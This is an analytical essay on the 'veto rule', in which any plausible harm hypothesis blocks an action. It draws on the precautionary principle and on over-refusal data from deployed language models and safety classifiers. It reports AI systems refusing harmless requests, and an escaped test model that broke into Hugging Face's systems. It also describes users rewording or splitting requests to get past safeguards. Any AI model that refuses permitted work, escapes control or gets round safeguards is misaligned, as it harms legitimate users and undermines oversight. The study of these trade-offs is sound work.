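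Unruh points out that counting stillness as doing harm would not help defenders of the constraint much, because every option would then do harm and they would presumably have to choose the least harmful one. An agent with no null action exempt from the veto would be in the same position. It would need a second rule for choosing among forbidden options, and its actions would be determined by that rule rather than by the veto.

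A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation is more like the person lying on the earthquake victim than like Henry, because its own incision put the patient in danger. The safe course is to close the wound first, but this takes dozens of actions, and some hypothesis might veto any one of them. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a similar trap. Someone sealed in a bomb shelter in Utah could do as much as they liked without affecting anyone outside, but buying the shelter, travelling there and stocking it would all have remote effects. Designers who rely on the exemption therefore have to make sure, before the agent starts a task, that it can stop safely at every stage.

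### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a version of this veto. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists called for precautions against any activity that "raises threats of harm", even before scientists have established cause and effect. The group also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reads the strong precautionary principle as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He adds a minimal test of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks one person's worry is enough. This is nearly the same as the veto rule, with regulation in place of refusal.

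Sunstein objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", not that it is too cautious, because regulation and inaction both create risks. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Suspending naval exercises to protect whales may leave the navy less prepared. Even a rule that only costs money can do harm, since large expenditures are associated with worse health. Sunstein discusses an American proposal to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from about five to more than 100. At the lower end, it is not obvious that the new limit would prevent more deaths than the spending would cause.

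This is premise 3 applied to governments, which have no exempt option. Sunstein explains that people overlook this because they dislike losses from the status quo more than they regret missing gains, assume that nature is benign, and concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind. These habits could also distort a plausible set. If designers find it easier to think of ways an agent could do damage than of people it could fail to help, few of their hypotheses will rule out the null action, and it will look safe because nobody has looked for its risks.

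Steel describes the resulting dilemma in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Weak versions of the principle, which say only that uncertainty does not justify inaction against serious threats, are true but trivial, while strong versions prohibit the same precautions they require. He rejects several easy replies. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence fails whenever the evidence for the precaution's own risks also meets it. Considering only one kind of danger at a time, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, ignores other dangers, such as resistant bacteria. The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not help regulators, because a regulation is something a government does. Nor would it help an AI system that protects people by cutting off a power supply or closing an account, since those are also actions.

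Philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle avoids the contradiction. It applies when nobody knows the probabilities, when the precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe and sacrifices very little, and when any alternative might be catastrophic. Steel objects that most decision rules agree in such easy cases, so these cases offer little guidance about harder ones. An agent with an exempt null action treats every case as if Gardiner's conditions held, because it assumes stopping is safe and gives no weight to what is lost by stopping.

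Steel's answer is proportionality, which Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains as two requirements. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency requires preferring less costly precautions among those that pass the first test. A version specifies how bad a possible harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what to do about it. Suppose the harm must be a catastrophe and the precaution is a carbon tax. Climate change could seriously harm many millions of people, so the principle recommends the tax. The tax might reduce the world's economic output in 2050 by between 1 and 3.5 per cent, but Steel does not consider that a catastrophe, so the principle does not also recommend against the tax. If any economic loss counted as harm, the principle would recommend both for and against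 the tax.

Applying the veto consistently would mean holding the null action to the same standard as every other action, and raising that standard until at least one option passes. Suppose a hypothesis can veto an action only if it predicts deaths. A delivery robot could then stop in an empty car park, but not on a railway crossing, where it would have to keep moving. The null action would no longer need a special exemption, but the agent would ignore every harm below the standard, including injuries. Manson objects that Steel never says clearly what a catastrophe is, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. An agent would need an answer when both acting and stopping might kill people, and even a high standard may then leave it without a permitted option.

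### An agent that stays where it is

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) proposes an economic model of choice that always leaves at least one option open. The model describes people who cannot settle on one probability for an uncertain event. It drops the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options, known as completeness. One option is better than another only if it is better under every probability estimate the person considers reasonable. Bewley also assumes that a person leaves the status quo only for something better in this sense, which he calls the *inertia assumption*.

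A contract that pays $100 if it rains next Sunday shows how inertia grows as the range of estimates widens. Someone who is sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and cares only about average gains, will buy the contract for anything below $50 and sell it for anything above. Someone who considers every estimate from 40 to 60 per cent reasonable will buy only below $40 and sell only above $60, and will not trade in between. If their range widens to 20 to 80 per cent, they will not trade between $20 and $80. Someone who cannot rule out any probability will not trade at any price between $0 and $100. Adding estimates inside the existing range makes no difference, just as an absorbed hypothesis adds no refusals.

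*Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that inertia also prevents a kind of inconsistency. Suppose a person cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even if the Paris salary falls slightly. Without inertia, the person might exchange the Paris job for the Rome job, then exchange that for the Paris job at the lower salary. Each exchange would seem acceptable, but the person would end up worse off under every estimate. A person with inertia, who moves only when the move is clearly better, would not make the first exchange.

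One dissenting estimate can keep Bewley's agent where it is, just as it can under the veto. But Bewley's agent uses each estimate to compare an option with the status quo, counting benefits as well as harms. Suppose the surgical robot has stopped with the wound open, and one hypothesis predicts that stitching will leave the patient with a painful scar. Under the veto, that hypothesis blocks the stitches. Under Bewley's rule, it favours them, because it also predicts that an open wound would be far worse. The more harmful the null action is, the more easily this agent leaves it. Premise 3 cannot leave the agent without an option, because the status quo is never worse than itself.

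The agent will still be stuck if each possible move is worse than staying under at least one estimate, even if staying is bad under all of them. For example, a hiker in a burning forest may have two paths and think that one is blocked, without knowing which. If taking a blocked path is worse than waiting, a hiker who follows this rule will stay where they are as the fire approaches.

The rule also requires a clear status quo, which a trader has but an agent in the middle of a task may not. For the robot, the status quo could be leaving the wound open, continuing the operation or handing over to a surgeon. Each choice would lead the robot to refuse different actions, and probability estimates can't determine which choice is right.

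### How easily a hypothesis becomes plausible

Premise 2 is the veto rule, and rejecting it means adopting a partial veto. Premise 3 makes the rule contradict itself only if the null action is not exempt. The case for paralysis therefore rests mainly on premise 1, whose truth depends on what "plausible" means.

If every hypothesis that fits the examples is plausible, premise 1 is true. "Every action after midnight is harmful" and "Doing nothing after midnight is harmful" both fit everything an agent has learned before midnight, so no evidence collected by then can refute either. The first vetoes every action after midnight, and the second vetoes the null action. Even a set containing only these two hypotheses would paralyse an agent with no other standard for plausibility.

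Designers can exclude such hypotheses by requiring simplicity, as Yudkowsky did, or a mechanism that explains the harm. The known safe examples then prevent vetoes of familiar work, such as processing ordinary invoices, even if the plausible set is very large. This assumes that harm means an increase in risk over the null action. Otherwise the remote effects of processing each invoice would count against doing it, and no example could show that those effects were harmless.

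Actions without a close precedent have no such protection. It is easy to find a credible way that a new pesticide or power source could cause harm, and often a credible way that doing without it could too. If none of an agent's possible actions has a close precedent, a moderately large set of reasonable hypotheses may well forbid all of them.

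## Over-refusal in deployed AI systems

A deployed language model behind several filters, any of which can block a request, roughly follows the veto rule, although it keeps no explicit list of harm hypotheses. The veto's safety guarantee does not carry over, because the filters are trained classifiers that may block requests by mistake, and none of them can be assumed to be right about every request. Deployed systems can still show how often cautious systems refuse harmless requests and whether systems that refuse more are safer.

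### How to measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model prompts that people have judged harmless and counting the refusals. The most informative of these prompts look dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "How do I blow up a balloon?", which a model may confuse with a question about blowing up a house. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of the same structure. OR-Bench, another benchmark, collects harmless prompts that look unsafe.

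The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 11.12 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, 4.22 per cent of those in XSTest and 2.80 per cent of those in BOLD, a set of prompts about people and groups taken from Wikipedia. None of these figures measures how often the model would refuse real users, because everyday requests are a different mixture.

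Over-refusal rates also depend on how replies are scored, since many replies are neither a clear refusal nor a full answer. Al Hasan and Biswas had two other language models label each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The two models' labels mostly matched on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful, so the audit measures over-refusal more reliably than it measures how well caution prevents harmful answers. Kim and Kim use a stricter standard, under which a partial refusal or an overly cautious answer to a harmless prompt does not count as compliance, so their rates are not directly comparable with those in the audit.

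### Refusing more without being safer

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected more than seven million replies. They calculated two rates for each model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer. These are the results on OR-Bench for five of the models:

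| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Of the 21 models, DeepSeek-R1-7B had the lowest over-refusal rate and Airavata-7B, an Indian model, had the highest. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. Across all the models, over-refusal and unsafe-answer rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032).

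This result rules out using a high refusal rate as evidence of safety, but it does not show that caution has no benefit. With only 21 models, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The correlation also combines differences in how well models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with differences in how readily they refuse when in doubt. Better discrimination reduces both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests, while greater readiness to refuse reduces harmful compliance but increases refusals of harmless requests. Across a varied group of models, these effects on the correlation can cancel out.

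Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of four models at two levels of caution. Anthropic ran each model once without instructions and once with the system prompt from its chat site, claude.ai, which includes safety instructions. The test prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful requests assisted, without and with the system prompt | Harmless requests refused, without and with the system prompt |
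|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33%, 0.80% | 0.59%, 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66%, 1.46% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06%, 0.46% | 0.01%, 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33%, 0.47% | 0%, 0.34% |

With the system prompt, every model assisted with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. The trade-off therefore exists within each model, even though it doesn't appear in a comparison of 21 different models. The increase in refusals of harmless requests was fairly small. Fable 5.1 assisted with about five fewer harmful requests in every hundred and refused about one more harmless request in every three hundred. Anthropic grades harmful requests strictly, so some of those counted as "assisted" are conversations in which the model discouraged drug use but gave procedural details.

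The trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal is steeper among the best models in the audit. None of the 21 models has lower rates of both than Qwen-2.5-7B. Falcon-3-7B complies with no harmful prompts, compared with 0.16 per cent for Qwen, but it refuses nearly 12 times as many harmless ones. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A veto is meant to eliminate this last fraction of a per cent, where reducing harmful compliance further may increase over-refusal the most.

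Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 per cent of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which would inflate their refusal rates, so Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted their comparisons for this. They also found much weaker protection against attacks on disabled people.

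### Refusals learned from wording

Many of these refusals seem to depend on particular words. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone create a website for debating controversial topics with a focus on free speech. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such models respond to superficial signs of risk instead of the purpose of the request.

Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the way developers teach models to refuse. In a typical safety dataset, the correct reply to a harmful request starts with a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by an explanation. To separate the two parts, Kim and Kim trained four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same but varying the replies. A model whose training replies to harmful requests contained only the explanation might answer a question about blowing up a house by pointing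 out that it is illegal and could kill people, without the stock phrase.

These are the shares of prompts with which Llama-3.1-8B complied after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two collections of harmful requests.

| Replies used in training | Harmless XSTest prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
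| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal phrase cut failures on harmless prompts from 61 to 29 per cent, although the model had received no new information about which requests were harmful. Merely moving the phrase from the beginning of the reply to the end raised compliance with harmless prompts from 39 to 60 per cent. Kim and Kim argue that opening with a stock phrase teaches the model to associate refusal with the surface features of harmful requests, so that "blow up" alone can trigger a refusal. They found the same trend with larger safety datasets.

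The change had little effect on safety. On four tests that use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, the explanation-only version complied with 20 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 21 per cent for the version trained on both parts. But its compliance with requests from MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 per cent. For Mistral-7B, another of the four models, compliance rose from 0 to 6 per cent, and to 8 per cent when the explanations named the requested action.

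Much of the over-refusal in these models was avoidable. It came from letting false harm hypotheses veto requests. One example is the hypothesis that any request to blow something up is harmful, which is false because someone may be asking how to blow up a balloon. Removing such hypotheses loses no safety.

The experiment cannot show that all over-refusal is avoidable, because the benchmark contains only prompts that people can recognise as harmless. But a vaccine developer and a weapons developer could use the same words to ask about growing a virus, so even a perfect reading of the request would leave two credible hypotheses about its purpose. Anthropic had to deal with many such requests when it released Claude Fable 5.

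### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and was open only to a small group of approved users. Separate classifiers checked Fable 5's traffic for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier detected one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. As under the veto, one detection was enough to stop Fable 5 from answering, but the null action was an answer from a weaker model rather than no answer.

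On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly dangerous research and the models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task.

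At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It acknowledged that the filter was too broad and said it had prioritized a fast and safe release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes blocking almost all biology queries at launch as a deliberate choice. The company expected many false positives but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

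This was a judgement about costs and benefits, which a strict veto does not allow, but the result was close to a veto on an entire subject. It had a high conservatism cost compared with an ideal filter, but it gave people in every other field access to the model sooner than no release at all would have.

The August post also explains why a better filter was hard to build. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims know this and can disguise their requests as ordinary research.

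### Who noticed the filter

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure covers all three classifiers and includes correct triggers. It counts sessions, not requests, and a single trigger can affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the filter again. The weaker model has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

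An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. If everyone had the same number of sessions, a 5 per cent average could mean that one user in twenty met the filter in every session and nobody else ever did. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes such a case. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every Claude Code session, including one in which his only input was "hello!". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

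### The August revision

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic introduced a narrower biology filter. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should flag and allow, to describe harmless uses in detail. After consulting internal and external experts, they produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85 per cent.

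Fable 5 now helped users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology coursework, and it helped medical staff with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Much of the original over-refusal was therefore avoidable in the same sense as in Kim and Kim's experiment. After more careful training, the classifier could distinguish a question about a blood test from one about a pathogen. But this took Anthropic about two months after the launch, and the classifier still blocked requests whose purpose was ambiguous.

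The remaining over-refusal is harder to estimate because Anthropic has described the 85 per cent reduction in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. If the tests used the same requests before and after, Anthropic later decided it could safely allow about 85 in every 100 of the requests that had originally triggered fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published with the next version in September, says instead that the filter fires 85 per cent less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the figure does not show how much the total number of fallbacks changed.

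Neither account gives the filter's false-positive rate for biology, or the share of harmless biology requests that it stops. That rate cannot be calculated from a relative reduction alone. An 85 per cent cut would leave the filter stopping about 14 per cent of harmless elementary questions if it had stopped 95 per cent at launch, but 6 per cent if it had stopped 40 per cent.

Anthropic also did not report the filter's false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous biology requests it misses. The August post says only that the company checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Without both rates before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell whether narrowing the filter reduced safety.

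The system card reports that on claude.ai, Fable 5 refused 0.59 per cent of harmless requests and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent. Anthropic measured these rates with the additional production safeguards switched off, so they cover only the model's own refusals and don't show how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests. In June, for example, the filter would probably have blocked a student's question about cell division before Fable 5 could answer it.

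### Harmless requests that count as correct blocks

Anthropic's definition of a false positive is also narrower than over-refusal, since it covers only flagged requests that the classifier was not supposed to flag. The classifier is supposed to flag virology research, so blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question counts as correct, even though the researcher loses Fable 5's help for no gain in safety. A filter with no false positives by this definition could still have a high conservatism cost.

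The remaining blocks may also hurt users the most. A person who wants help with a blood test probably loses little when Opus answers instead of Fable, but a drug designer may lose a great deal. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5 had helped its protein specialists do parts of their drug design work about ten times faster. In September it reported that nearly half of the protein binders Mythos 5.1 designed had worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent.

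For example, suppose 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch each lost 1 unit of value, and the other 15, all from researchers, each lost 20. The total loss would be 385 units. Eliminating the 85 low-loss fallbacks would reduce the number of fallbacks by 85 per cent, but the total loss by only 22 per cent.

Better classification cannot recover most of that value if a request's purpose is not clear from its text. Anthropic has instead begun to check who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. Verification adds evidence that the text lacks, but it is slow and initially limited to organisations in the United States.

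### The wider safety margin in Fable 5.1

In its August post, Anthropic used the term "safety margin" for requests that are very likely harmless but the classifier still blocks as a precaution. The revision narrowed this margin for biology. In the Fable 5.1 system card, dated 1 September, Anthropic said it chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity in the new model. For biology, Fable 5.1 kept the same safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic judged that the new model still fell short of the company's next risk level, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but was not certain.

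The margin was wider because Fable 5.1 had become better at cyberattacks. Its cyber filter was more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5, but produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

Part of that improvement came from a change in what Anthropic counted as too risky. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps people defend their own software. It still barred the model from looking for them in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers, and from writing code that exploits them. Allowing a whole category of requests is closer to pruning a hypothesis than to applying it more accurately. Anthropic had done the opposite earlier in the year, when it restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension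 and added a classifier that it acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model. It did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. To stop this, the cyber filter would have to block many ordinary questions about fixing and testing software. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided, in which case blocking those questions would add little safety.

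Anthropic kept its restrictions on biology in another release. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes Fable 5.2 as having strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. It directs biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos through the verification programme, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Researchers who do not qualify, or do not want to wait, can use the weaker model or take their work to another company.

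## Lost competitiveness and the pressure to drop hypotheses

Users who meet too many refusals can go elsewhere, and some researchers blocked by Anthropic's filters have done so. This suggests an argument that the veto rule cannot last in a competitive market:

1. Refused users turn to a less cautious system.
2. The developer loses their business.
3. The cheapest way to win it back is to drop the hypothesis that blocks the most work.

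If every step holds, competition removes the hypotheses that most reduce competitiveness from the plausible set, one after another, whether or not they are true. Most of the evidence on the first two steps comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders often need the same help.

### Where refused users go

In the best-documented case, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open AI models, on the weekend of 11 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, on its own machines,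 and did in hours what would usually have taken days. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) names the commercial models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

The intruder turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Bianco (2026) notes in *The safety penalty* that OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for that test. The refusals therefore hindered only the defenders.

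Other security researchers have also met refusals, but not all of them moved to a rival. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he still uses Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to analyse attack code. A team at ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, found that many models refused when it named a known vulnerability and asked for signs that someone had exploited it. The team then described the same investigation as a server making unexpected connections, and most models completed the task, although one refused every version.

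Some people would use open models even if no model refused their requests. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, has his team search for vulnerabilities with local models so that sensitive findings cannot leak. Hugging Face was also glad that no stolen credentials left its own systems. TechTarget cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, which is a reason to use several models regardless of their refusal policies.

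Many of these sources have a commercial interest. Bianco, who calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty", works for Talos, Cisco's security research group. ExtraHop's chief executive wants defenders to be free to switch models, and security companies are building products that let them do so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for more powerful models without restrictions, and Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that his business depends on open models. In its own disclosure, the company was milder, advising security teams to have a capable model of their own ready but adding that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

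The accounts show that refusals drive away some legitimate users, but none gives a rate. Bianco recommends that organisations monitor how often models refuse their requests. These records would be better evidence than anecdotes, especially if they also included what happened to each refused task.

### What refusal achieves when others will answer

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, and users take 60 per cent of each kind to another system, which answers them. The refusals prevent 40 harms and leave 360 harmless tasks undone.

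Without displacement, the refusals would have averted 100 harms and prevented 900 harmless tasks. Both figures have fallen by the same proportion, so the refusals still prevent nine harmless tasks for each harm they avert. Displacement makes the veto less effective here but hardly changes whether it is worthwhile, except that switching takes some effort. If moving a task elsewhere wastes a tenth of its value, the 540 displaced harmless tasks add a loss equal to 54 tasks, and the loss per averted harm rises from nine tasks to a little over ten.

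The result changes much more if one group moves more readily than the other:

| Harmful requests repeated elsewhere | Harmless requests repeated elsewhere | Harms averted | Harmless tasks undone | Tasks undone per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 360 | 9 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 540 | 54 |
| 30% | 80% | 70 | 180 | 2.6 |

Critics of the safeguards are mostly concerned with the third row. Bianco argues that attackers do not need to trick a model into helping, because they can choose one that does not refuse. He says state-sponsored groups banned from commercial models moved to their own. He thinks defenders are less able to do this, because few organisations can run a large model in-house as Hugging Face did.

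Bianco's colleagues at Talos, however, studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The hackers mostly used closed commercial models and easily got around the guardrails, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so they may under-represent hackers who had switched entirely to open models. Still, many attackers were evidently still using closed models. This only partly supports the veto, because refusing a request also prevents no harm if the hacker rewords it and succeeds.

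Open models are also becoming better substitutes. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. They found that it could build complete cyberattacks autonomously and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a US government centre had separately described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from it too. As such models spread, other systems will probably answer a larger share of the refused requests from both attackers and defenders.

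Displacement matters to a developer that wants less harm in the world, because its refusals avert only 40 of the 100 harms. A developer that mainly wants to avoid blame loses the same harmless business but gets the full benefit of its refusals, because none of the 100 harms will involve its model.

### Whether caution costs business

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from the Hugging Face case that American companies were only making themselves less competitive by limiting tasks that Chinese models would perform. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) provides some support for this, describing GLM-5.2 climbing the usage charts on developer platforms. But GLM-5.2 also came close to the leading American models at a lower price, so its popularity may have had little to do with refusals.

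Overall rankings do not show that caution has held Anthropic back. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic had released it with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. A company can therefore refuse many requests and still have the top-ranked model. However, the ranking measures performance on tests, and doesn't show how many security researchers or biologists stopped paying for Claude. If refusals mainly affect a few professions, a company may lose much of its business with them but see little change in its total sales.

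Too little caution can also lose customers. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. Fable 5 returned to general access on 1 July. During those weeks, Anthropic lost customers who had never asked a security question. Dropping the harm hypothesis that blocks the most security work would have risked a longer suspension.

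Some vetoes help the developer's business. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that made it less useful to people building advanced language models. Anthropic said it did not want to help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate protections. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that the measure looked far more like a defence of the company's lead, and Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible classifier. Whatever Anthropic's motive, a company has a commercial reason to doubt harm hypotheses whose vetoes drive customers away and to believe those whose vetoes hinder rivals. Competition can therefore leave the plausible set with too few of the first kind and too many of the second.

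### Verified access

A developer can verify users, as Anthropic does for biologists, instead of refusing everyone or dropping a hypothesis. For a verified defender, the hypothesis that answering would help an attacker becomes much less probable, but its veto still applies to everyone else.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. When asked for a working demonstration of an attack using a published vulnerability, the standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected software. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a small group of partners, did so. OpenAI explained that it had trained this last model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than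 GPT-5.5. The levels therefore differ almost entirely in their permitted sets.

Anthropic widened its own programme in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models block most cyber work. Approved users can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
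|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | investigating attacks, analysing malware | organisations and individuals | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised test attacks, writing exploits | organisations | two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised test attacks on power grids and similar systems | organisations, reviewed with the US government | none |

Hugging Face's analysis of its intruder seems to fit the first tier. But the attacker moved through several internal systems in a single weekend, so a decision within two days could have come too late. Verification helps in an emergency mainly if defenders apply before they need it. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the attack, and announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. This let Hugging Face return to OpenAI's models without OpenAI loosening its safeguards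 for everyone.

Verification also burdens legitimate users. Individuals must show a government identity document to join Anthropic's programme, and Anthropic keeps most participants' data to watch for misuse. Smaller testing firms that want Red Team Access may have to produce certificates, reports and a business registration at least a year old. Approved users still have some requests refused. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, complained that answers were inconsistent and that limits changed almost daily, even inside the special programmes.

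Some harmless users will not apply for verification. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer controls. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. This was probably a mistake by the filter, because according to Anthropic's help page, developers do not need verification for everyday secure development, such as patching known problems. The engineer objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of privacy, and pointed out that criminals need no approval. Such a user is one of the harmless 900 in the illustration, and a verification programme recovers their task only if the task is valuable enough to justify applying.

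Money can lower some of these barriers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, favoured this general approach after the Hugging Face attack. He agreed that the guardrails had created an opening for competitors, but thought American companies should keep the guardrails and change who gets access.

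### The pause that Anthropic gave up

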